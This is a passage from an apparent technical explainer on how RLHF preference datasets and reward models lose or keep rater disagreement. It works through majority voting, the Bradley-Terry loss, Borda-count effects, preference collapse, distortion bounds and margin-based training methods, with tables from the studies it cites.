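If raters are split over two responses, a reward model should ideally give them similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. The first column of figures below comes from a model trained to predict raters' combined 1-to-5 scores. The other columns show how often an AI judge picked a winner instead of calling a tie.

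| How raters judged the pair | Gap between predicted scores, HelpSteer2 | AI judge picks a winner, HelpSteer2 | AI judge picks a winner, MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the winner | 1.57 | 64.6% | 73.1% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 | 51.9% | 42.6% |
| Divided | 1.22 | 57.3% | 73.8% |
| Strongly divided | 1.34 | 65.0% | 76.0% |

The researchers describe the gaps on divided and agreed pairs as similar, which is a little strong because 1.22 is more than a fifth smaller than 1.57. On divided pairs, the reward model still scored one response clearly higher, and the gap was larger when raters were strongly divided. The AI judge picked a winner on strongly divided pairs at least as often as on agreed pairs.

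They also tested whether the size of the gap could identify the disputed pairs. Suppose raters were strongly divided over one pair but not over another. With standard reward models, including two large public ones, picking the pair with the smaller gap as the divided one would be right between 40% and 49% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's didn't help.

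AI judges also tended to favour certain kinds of response. When one response in a divided pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it usually preferred one that encouraged the user to seek professional help.

On unclear prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several possible meanings, and 6.94 to responses that asked the user what they meant. A chatbot that answered the headache question with "Have you hit your head?" might therefore score lower than one that listed every possibility. Some raters would prefer the list and others the question, but a developer who relied on the judge wouldn't find out that they disagreed.

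### Who disagrees with whom

Outvoting a rater on one comparison does little harm. It matters more if the same people are outvoted every time, so developers need to know whether disagreement depends on which groups raters belong to.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses. They chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to devote some conversations to their values and some to subjects that people around them disagree about. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a good response. All participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

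Participants mostly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their values, with answers spread widely on both sides of an average of 54.

The ranking of the models depended on where the raters lived. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because the results also varied noticeably between random samples of 100 participants. The ranking also depended on the topic. Claude 2 did well in conversations on any subject the participant liked but poorly on controversial ones, and Zephyr did the reverse.

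The rankings might differ only because the groups asked about different things, so Kirk and colleagues compared people who had asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had all asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed, although these participants weren't necessarily scoring the same responses.

Another experiment simulated what happens when one group chooses for everyone. The researchers repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, selected the model those people rated highest, and checked how well it suited others. Drawing only men produced worse choices for the whole American sample. Drawing only white people seemed to produce slightly better choices for the whole sample than drawing a representative group, but worse ones for people who weren't white, a loss that the overall average doesn't show.

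Even the most popular model's response had only a 45% chance of coming first among four in the American sample. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but participants would still have preferred another response more than half the time.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, began with a larger survey. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and picked one of four responses to each. The researchers had prepared three of the four responses, two expressing opposing values and one balancing them. The contrasts included secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus economic and physical security.

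In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced position, but substantial numbers fell on each side of both contrasts. Much of the disagreement is therefore between people in the same country, so hiring raters from several countries is not enough to capture it. The survey may somewhat exaggerate the spread, because each person saw only about seven prompts per contrast, and with so few, some people choosing at random would have ended up clearly on one side.

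The 21 language models given the same prompts differed far less than the people did. Almost all of their English responses were on the secular and self-expressive side, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four responses to a prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

Preference data can miss disagreement when raters aren't shown the options they would disagree about. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and one rater would like the chatbot to mention faith while another would prefer a secular reply. If both responses are secular, the raters may well pick the same one, and their agreement would hide a difference that matters to them. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. Community Alignment, a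 dataset collected this way, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study their disagreement directly.

Other studies give less reason to expect disagreement along demographic lines. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten raters from a pool of 550, mostly American and British, judged each scenario. Different demographic groups chose actions that showed a particular trait at similar rates. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), even board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether chatbots' responses were therapeutically appropriate. The paper attributes this to their different professional frameworks, not their demographics, though it also cites a safety dataset in which demographics did predict disagreement. Demographic traits also explained very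 little of the variation in the harm scores that Li and colleagues collected. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that the same rater may also judge differently as conditions change.

A developer therefore can't assume that one rater from each demographic group will represent everyone in it. But small average differences between groups can still determine which model wins, as they may have done in PRISM.

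### How disagreement leaves the data

Many datasets record no disagreement about individual items because only one person judged each one. Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PRISM both had one rater per prompt. If a developer had asked only one of the five headache raters, no one could later calculate an agreement rate or tell that the pair was contentious. The disagreement would still leave some trace across the dataset, since raters would favour the more cautious answer to about 40% of similar prompts. What a reward model learns from that mixture depends on its training formula.

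Zhang and colleagues report that majority voting is standard practice when several people judge the same item. Under this rule, the headache label narrowly becomes A. If 60% of all possible raters prefer A, the majority in a new group of five would choose A 68% of the time. A developer could make the label more reliable by asking 101 people, whose majority would choose A about 98% of the time. But if the same 60–40 split recurred on thousands of similar prompts, the cautious answer, B, would then almost never win, even though two in five people prefer it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

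Using check questions with fixed answers can lead a developer to discard raters as well as labels. Suppose the developer decides that B is the correct answer to the headache question and dismisses people who fail several checks like it. Rater 3, who worries about the cost of seeing a doctor, might fail them all. The developer would then lose rater 3's opinion on every later comparison, including those unrelated to medicine. Scale AI reduced this risk by using only items on which several trusted raters agreed. For Community Alignment, people also audited raters' written explanations, which can reveal carelessness without requiring a particular answer.

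In adjudication, another person settles the dispute, or the raters discuss it until they agree, as they did at GlobalLogic. A doctor who reviewed the headache pair might choose B, and the database would store B with no record of the disagreement. Coyne's separate questions suggest that a doctor is better placed to settle a medical fact than to decide how to talk to an anxious person. Since psychiatrists disagree about similar questions, the label may also depend on which expert the developer asks.

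Finally, a developer can delete the disputed items. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three people judged each pair by a written criterion. The researchers discarded 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the three couldn't agree. This left 3,725 pairs, which implies that they deleted roughly 900 for disagreement.

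Deletion is easier to defend in *Omni-Reward* than for the headache pair. Each item had an explicit criterion, so a disagreement was more likely to come from an ambiguous criterion or a mistake than from different priorities. *Omni-Reward* reports a Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, of 0.701. But the three annotators were computer science PhD students who also co-wrote the paper, so this doesn't show that other people would agree. Because the contentious pairs were deleted, the benchmark also doesn't measure how a reward model handles them.

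*Omni-Reward* deleted these pairs from a test, whereas *HelpSteer2* deleted disputed pairs from training data. The public version of HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs, compared with the 12,000 that Zhang and colleagues studied. If the headache pair were among those removed, a reward model trained on the remaining pairs would still have to score answers to headache questions, but it would have no examples showing that people disagree about them.

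### When disagreement is a mistake

Some disagreement should be removed. Suppose half the warning signs in response B are wrong, and raters 4 and 5 didn't notice. A developer who kept their votes as a minority view would teach the reward model that false medical information is fairly good. Correcting the label wouldn't suppress either rater's view, because both wanted accurate warnings. By Zhang and colleagues' count, errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Votes from careless raters and saboteurs can also look like minority opinions.

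Majority voting is good at filtering out such mistakes. If each rater has a 75% chance of finding the right answer, the majority of three will be right 84% of the time and the majority of five 90% of the time. But voting filters out a minority's judgements just as effectively when the minority is not mistaken.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people and found that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Toxicity may be an especially favourable case, because a minority of raters may recognise an insult that others miss. The result doesn't show that keeping every dissenting vote would make medical answers more accurate.

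A developer may also have good reasons not to satisfy a sincere minority, such as people who want a chatbot to explain how to hit a pet. Zhang and colleagues accept that some developers will want one consistent policy on divided questions, for example refusing whenever any user thinks the model should. But a developer can't apply that policy using only majority labels. If four raters want the chatbot to comply and one objects, the majority label is "comply" and omits the objection that should have triggered a refusal.

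## How a reward model turns labels into scores

A developer can avoid majority voting by training the reward model on all five labels for the headache question, three for A and two for B. The model still gives each response a single score, and the training formula determines how much the two votes for B affect those scores.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and the training loss

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common way to train a reward model uses the Bradley-Terry model:

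$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores that the reward model gives to two responses to the same prompt, and $e$ is about 2.718. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap $r_A - r_B$ into the probability that raters pick A, which is 50% for a gap of 0 and 73% for a gap of 1.

The reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of 102 and 101, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone thought the response was good. A rater who thinks both headache answers are bad can't lower both scores by choosing between them.

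During training, an algorithm adjusts the reward model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of labels, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. For label $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^+$ is the chosen response and $y_i^-$ is the rejected one. The reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x, y)$. A label adds almost nothing to the loss if the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and a lot if it scores much lower.

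| Score gap in favour of A | Chance of A that the gap implies | Loss if the vote is 3–2 | Loss if the vote is 5–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.713 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.249 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 4.000 | 0.00005 |

With a 3–2 vote, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability that the majority's choice is preferred equals its share of the votes, 60%. The gap between the two responses' scores is then $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

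When raters vote 5–0 for A over B, no gap between the two scores is best, because a wider one always lowers the loss a little further. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) deals with this by adding a penalty for large scores, a form of regularisation. Its formula gives a gap of about 2.1 for the unanimous vote when the penalty coefficient is 0.1, and about 3.9 when it is 0.01. The votes are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of coefficient determines how strongly the reward model appears to favour A.

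The same problem arises if the developer takes a majority vote first, because the file then contains one label for A and none for B.

In practice, a reward model learns from many prompts at once, so its score for a headache answer also depends on labels for other medical questions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, even training on every rater's label did not help reward models give closer scores to two answers when raters disagreed about which was better.

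### One scale and random error

The formula assumes that all responses to a prompt lie on one scale of quality. If raters pick A over B 60% of the time and B over a third response, C, 60% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 0.81, so raters should pick A over C 69% of the time. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences can run in a circle when a different quality matters most in each comparison. Someone might prefer A to B because it is shorter, B to C because it is more complete, and C to A because it is kinder, and no set of scores can reproduce those choices.

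The formula also treats differences between raters as random error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to giving each response a hidden reward, adding random noise, and having the rater pick the response with the higher total. The hidden rewards are the same for every rater, so under this model rater 3 picked A and rater 5 picked B because their noise differed, not because of the cost of a doctor's visit.

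Economists use the same formula, which they call a binary logit model, to study consumers' choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that when raters have different preferences, using the formula means making an assumption about how to combine those preferences. A developer who uses it is therefore choosing a voting rule, even if they consider the formula neutral.

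### Weak consensus and lasting conflict

Five raters who each pick A 60% of the time will, on average, cast three votes for A and two for B. A group in which three raters always pick A and two always pick B will give the same split. A particular group of the first kind might split 4–1 by chance, but this difference disappears when the developer draws a new rater from a large pool for every label. Each label is then A with a probability of 60% in both cases, so collecting more labels wouldn't distinguish them.

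Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result and add the possibility that raters have no preference. Applied to the headache answers, three very different pools produce the same labels:

| Pool of raters | Labels for A | Same rater gives the same answer twice | Would use a "no preference" button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm: everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 0% |
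| Divided: 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Indifferent: 20% always pick A, 80% toss a coin | 60% | 60% | 80% |

A reward model trained on the labels alone learns a score gap of 0.41 in all three pools, but the developer should probably treat them differently. In the lukewarm pool, either answer would do. In the divided pool, the developer needs to find out which users want which answer. In the indifferent pool, most of the labels contain no information about the responses.

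Asking raters the same question more than once can reveal lasting disagreement between them. Saravanan and colleagues show that the developer should take how often two different raters disagree and subtract how often a rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. The difference is zero in the lukewarm pool (48% − 48%) and 48 percentage points in the divided one (48% − 0%).

Repeats can't always separate a weak preference from indifference, so the developer would need the "no preference" button as well. Storing an anonymous identifier for each rater would also let researchers look for patterns across that person's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise choices alone can't reveal the types of rater in a mixed group, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

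Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data that fits their assumptions. They assume that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, but a real rater may remember the first answer and repeat it. They also assume that indifferent raters choose at random, but a real rater without a preference may habitually click the response on the left. Such a rater would seem to have a firm opinion unless the developer also swapped the order of the responses.

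### How much of the strength survives

In the headache example, raters 1 to 3 prefer A with a strength of 1, and raters 4 and 5 prefer B with a strength of 3. If strengths for B count as negative, the average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 3 − 3) / 5 = −0.6, which favours B. But if all five raters always pick the response they prefer, the vote is 3–2 for A, and the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. This difference would be the same however strongly raters 4 and 5 preferred B, even if they thought that A could kill someone.

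Oddly, the labels contain more information about strength if raters make mistakes. Suppose that each rater's strength is their own score gap and that they err as the logistic formula assumes. Raters 1 to 3 then pick A 73% of the time, and raters 4 and 5 pick it 5% of the time:

$$\frac{3 \times 0.731 + 2 \times 0.047}{5} \approx 0.46$$

Raters now choose A about 46% of the time. B gets the majority because raters who weakly prefer A mistakenly pick the other response more often than those who strongly prefer B. The reward model fits a gap of −0.17, which has the same sign as the average preference strength but is less than a third of its size.

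This way of recording strength soon reaches a limit, because someone who already picks B 95% of the time can't pick it much more often. If the two strengths of 3 rose to 10, the average would fall from −0.6 to −3.4, but raters would still choose A 44% of the time. If four raters preferred A with a strength of 1 and one preferred B with a strength of 10, the average would be −1.2, but raters would choose A 58% of the time. Under this formula, a slight gain in readability for four people can outweigh a serious danger to a fifth.

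Real raters probably don't err in such a convenient way. Someone who barely cares probably slips more often than someone who cares a lot. But a rater who didn't read the responses will make mistakes however much is at stake, and a rater with a weak preference for short answers may choose them every time.

### Why the other responses matter

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on labels affected by hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. The term "Borda count" comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks lower.

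With only two responses, the Borda winner is the majority winner. Adding a third response can change the order of the other two. Suppose the developer adds response C, a clumsily worded copy of B. Raters 1 to 3 prefer A to B and B to C, while raters 4 and 5 prefer B to C and C to A.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
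| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest average because it always beats its own bad copy. If each pair appears equally often, the scores that best fit these votes put B about 0.3 above A. That gap implies that raters pick A over B 42% of the time, but the actual figure is still 60% because no rater's preferences have changed.

Raters could exploit this. If raters 1 to 3 falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would rank first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. Contractors seem unlikely to do so, because they rarely know which other responses are in the dataset and can lose their jobs for failing checks. An organised group of users on a public voting site may be more likely to try it.

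The paper's example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Poorer students would benefit greatly from the information. Mentioning the grants has the higher average benefit, but leaving them out has the higher Borda count.

The two methods give the same order when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons, even with unlimited data. In their model, a person with a given hidden context always picks the response they prefer, so the labels lack the information about preference strength that mistakes would provide.

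The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. Developers usually collect only a few comparisons per prompt and train a neural network that generalises across prompts. The theorem identifies the voting rule built into the formula, but it doesn't show how often a commercial reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order.

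### A reward model that outputs a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues also designed a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. One version describes the range by an average $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and predicts:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

The formula follows Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, including its cumulative normal curve $\Phi$. Each response has its own spread, as in the general version of the law, rather than the shared spread of the simplest version. A wide spread is meant to show that hidden context matters a lot for that response.

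The 60% vote for A fixes only the fraction inside the brackets, at about 0.25, so a single pair can't determine the spread. The averages could be 0.25 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 2.5 apart with a combined spread of 10. The reward model has to learn the spread from other comparisons.

The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained the reward model on both kinds of label without marking which was which. They then checked whether it scored harmful responses above safe ones on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

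| Reward model trained on the combined labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using a near-worst case | 13.4% | 66.2% |

(The ranges come from a version that assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.)

The near-worst case is the bottom 1% of the range. It suits jailbreaks because a response that is very helpful but also harmful will score high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. In the headache example, this rule might penalise any answer that some raters strongly dislike. The improvement depends on this cautious rule, since using the average of the range did worse than using a single score.

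The reward model's scores also indicated that something was missing. In the version with an average and a spread, the responses accounted for 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels. This case is unusually clear because the raters had received two different sets of instructions. The researchers tested only the scores and didn't train a chatbot on them, so the experiment doesn't show that a finished chatbot would resist more jailbreaks.

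### From 60/40 to 98/2

A gap of 0.41 is small, but training the language model can make it much larger. Developers reward the model for high scores and penalise it for departing from the model they started with. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the standard goal as maximising:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

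Here $\pi$ gives the trained model's probability of producing each response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the starting model's. The first term is the average score of the trained model's responses. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If training reaches the best possible result, the odds of producing A instead of B are:

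$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1. Dividing the score gap of $\ln 1.5$ by this weight makes it ten times larger, so the odds of A over B become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The trained model produces A about 98% of the time and B about 2%.

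| Penalty weight | Share of A if the starting model produces it 50% of the time | Share of A if the starting model produces it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

A small difference in how raters err can therefore have a large effect. If the five raters have the same opinions, held with the same strengths, but choose by the logistic formula, A gets 46% of the labels and the same training produces A about 15% of the time instead of 98%.

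Xiao and colleagues emphasise the influence of the starting model. If it rarely produces A, the trained model may underuse A even with a perfect reward model, as with the 14% in the table. If the starting model never produces a response, no score can make the trained model produce it. Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when the trained model virtually ignores a minority preference.

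In a test of how strongly real starting models favour one response over another, two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, generated pairs of responses. The starting model often gave one response in a pair a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. Length may explain part of this, because each added word lowers a text's probability. A particular wording can also be rare even if the advice it gives is common, because a chatbot can word a short, calm headache answer in thousands of ways.

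Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that a 60/40 preference should produce a 60/40 mix of responses. Models trained with their first version sometimes generated nonsense, including a reply that repeated "thank" hundreds of times. A revised version applied the new term only to text to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability. On Llama-2-7B with a penalty weight of 1, the revised version reduced their measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57, but the average response more than doubled in length.

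These experiments don't test the jump from 60/40 to 98/2. The researchers compared the trained model with scores already divided by the penalty weight, so amplification caused by a small weight doesn't count as a mismatch. They also acknowledge that a reward model often fits its training labels too closely, in which case the weight may partly correct the scores. Developers can also limit the effect by stopping training before it reaches the theoretical optimum. The 98/2 split is that optimum for the standard formula under these settings, and the paper doesn't report how far any commercial chatbot moves toward it.

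Whether a chatbot should match the raters' split is also debatable. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, a chatbot that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. One that picks A or B at random in the same proportions satisfies only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because it often gives A to users who want B and B to users who want A. If the votes for B were mistakes, the chatbot would also repeat those mistakes 40% of the time. The case for a mix is stronger when variety is valuable in itself, as in fiction, or when giving millions of people the same answer would hide one side of a moral dispute.

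### How much average benefit can suffer

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how well a policy trained on comparisons can serve users on average. They define distortion as the average benefit users get from the best possible policy divided by the average benefit they get from the trained one, in the worst case over all possible groups of users. A distortion of 2 means that users could get, on average, half the benefit that the best policy would give them.

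In their model, each user has a benefit between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between responses by the Bradley-Terry formula. A number $k$ sets how reliably users pick the response that benefits them more. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

Gölz and colleagues suggest a $k$ of about 4.6, which means that 1% of the time, users pick the worst possible response over the best. The limit is then about 2.34.

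A version of the proof with round numbers shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 19% of users get a benefit of 1 from a headache answer that includes warning signs and nothing from any other answer. The other 81% get nothing from that answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always picks the answer with warning signs, while the majority picks against it only 61% of the time because the difference matters little to them. As a result, every comparison splits about 50/50. The answer with warning signs has an average benefit of about 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others, but the labels don't distinguish it from them, so if there are many other answers, a developer could find it only by luck.

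RLHF's guarantee is weaker than this limit. Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, its distortion at $k$ = 4.6 is at most about 5.5. If the model can only move a limited distance from its starting point, the worst case grows exponentially with $k$. That result depends on a case where most comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the responses that the trained model will choose between. Lambert's advice to collect comparisons on the model's own responses should make this less likely, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can be when comparisons are collected this way.

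An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the best possible guarantee, 2.34 in this example. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat on average in comparisons, rather than giving each response a score. With the clumsy copy of B in the dataset, Nash learning without restrictions would still choose A, because A beats both other responses. It would also choose A every time if A and B were the only options, so the two raters who wanted B would never get it.

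These are worst-case results for one prompt with unlimited comparisons. They also hold only if a benefit of 0.5 to one user equals a benefit of 0.5 to another, which nobody knows how to check. Gölz and colleagues don't measure the distortion of any real chatbot, and typical losses could be far smaller.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) ran a small test using real people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and used separate ratings to measure the benefit. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 under Nash learning, and 1.08 when the policy could give different groups different coffees. Both figures are well below 2.34, but a person who gets the wrong coffee loses very little compared with what a few headache users could lose.

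## Methods that keep more of the judgement

Training can use only what the dataset records, so researchers have tried storing more with each label: how strong or divided the preference was, who gave it and why, or which criterion they applied. Developers can combine these records with reward models that output a range of scores, consistency checks on raters, or facts about the user. Some records cost much more to collect than others, and in several projects a language model supplied them instead of a rater.

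### Strength of preference

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had raters grade each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Earlier projects had collected such grades and thrown them away, but Meta put them into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\big)$$

The four grades have margins $m$ of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A score gap of 1 in favour of the chosen response adds 0.31 to the loss without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the two scores further apart.

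In the headache example, raters 1 to 3 slightly prefer A (a margin of 1/3) and raters 4 and 5 strongly prefer B (a margin of 1). The loss is then smallest when A scores 0.26 above B, compared with 0.41 without margins. The two strong votes reduce A's lead but don't reverse it, because each label has a limited influence on the scores, however large its margin.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an NVIDIA project, compared the margin with the simpler method of multiplying each label's loss by the strength of the preference. A vote with a strength of 3 counts as three votes. For the headache answers, this gives A three votes and B six, so B scores 0.69 above A. The weighting reverses the ranking, as adding up the strengths would, and depends on the same doubtful comparison between raters.

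NVIDIA tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a public set of pairs in which one response is known to be better.

| How training uses strength | Accuracy, trained from scratch | Accuracy, starting from a model trained on helpfulness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Adds a margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Multiplies the loss | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Multiplying helped by about one point in both cases, while the margin hardly helped at all. Meta had reported that its margin could improve the accuracy of its helpfulness model, especially on pairs where the responses clearly differed. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta removed the margin because the improvements diminished with more data. A large enough set of ordinary labels may therefore work about as well as a smaller set of graded ones.

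The grades can also help check a reward model. Llama 2's helpfulness model predicted raters' choices 80.7% of the time when they had marked one response as significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had marked it as negligibly better or were unsure. Its overall accuracy of 63.2% does not show this difference. Meta argued that accuracy on the clear pairs matters most for improving the chatbot.

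For some prompts, Llama 3's raters also improved the response they had chosen. The reward model then learned from a ranking with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. A rater who thinks both headache answers are bad can pick A and add a question about a blow to the head, which records that A wasn't good enough. Editing is a lot more work than clicking on a grade.

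### Division among raters

Strength describes one rater's preference, whereas division describes how a group splits. Recording it properly requires several people per pair, which most developers don't pay for. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to estimate it without hiring anyone. They had Llama-3 70B, a language model, judge each training pair ten times with some randomness in its answers, and turned the split into a margin:

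$$m = \frac{\left|\,k - n/2\,\right|}{n/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judgements and $k$ is the number that favour one of the two responses. If all ten judgements agree, $m$ is 1; if they split six to four, it is 0.2; and if they split evenly, it is 0. The reward model therefore has to separate the scores further on pairs where more of the language model's judgements agree.

To test this, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The researchers then measured the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions, with 1 being a perfect match.

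| Test pairs | Number | Ordinary reward model | With the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with several good answers | 106 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Prompts with one correct answer | 44 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| From datasets used in training | 100 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| From PRISM, not used in training | 25 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The pattern makes sense, since the margin helped where people can disagree and did no harm elsewhere. But the PRISM result is based on 25 pairs, and the method made predictions slightly worse on two of the four training datasets.

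Ten judgements from one language model are also a poor substitute for judgements from ten people, since even 21 different models varied far less than people did in the Community Alignment survey. The model's ten judgements of the headache answers may all agree for reasons unrelated to how people would vote.

A more specific weakness is that the formula measures how much the ten judgements agree but not which response they favour. Suppose the file's only human label is rater 3's vote for A, and the language model picks B all ten times. Despite this, the margin is 1, and the reward model has to score A even further above B. A margin that became negative when the language model disagreed with the rater would avoid this. Padmakumar and colleagues present their method as a stopgap for developers who can't afford to collect labels again, and they acknowledge that synthetic judgements may misrepresent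 groups of users.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) uses real votes from the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, some of which many people had judged. For one pair of summaries, 22 people all chose the same one, and for another the vote was split 11 to 11. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one selected at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

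The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate model on 1,267 unseen comparisons, and the low-agreement set produced the least accurate. The researchers suggest that obvious comparisons teach a reward model only superficial features, and that it needs some hard ones to learn the rest. They also compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of a separate set of summaries.

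| Training set | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

(The figures are rank correlations with the experts' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.)

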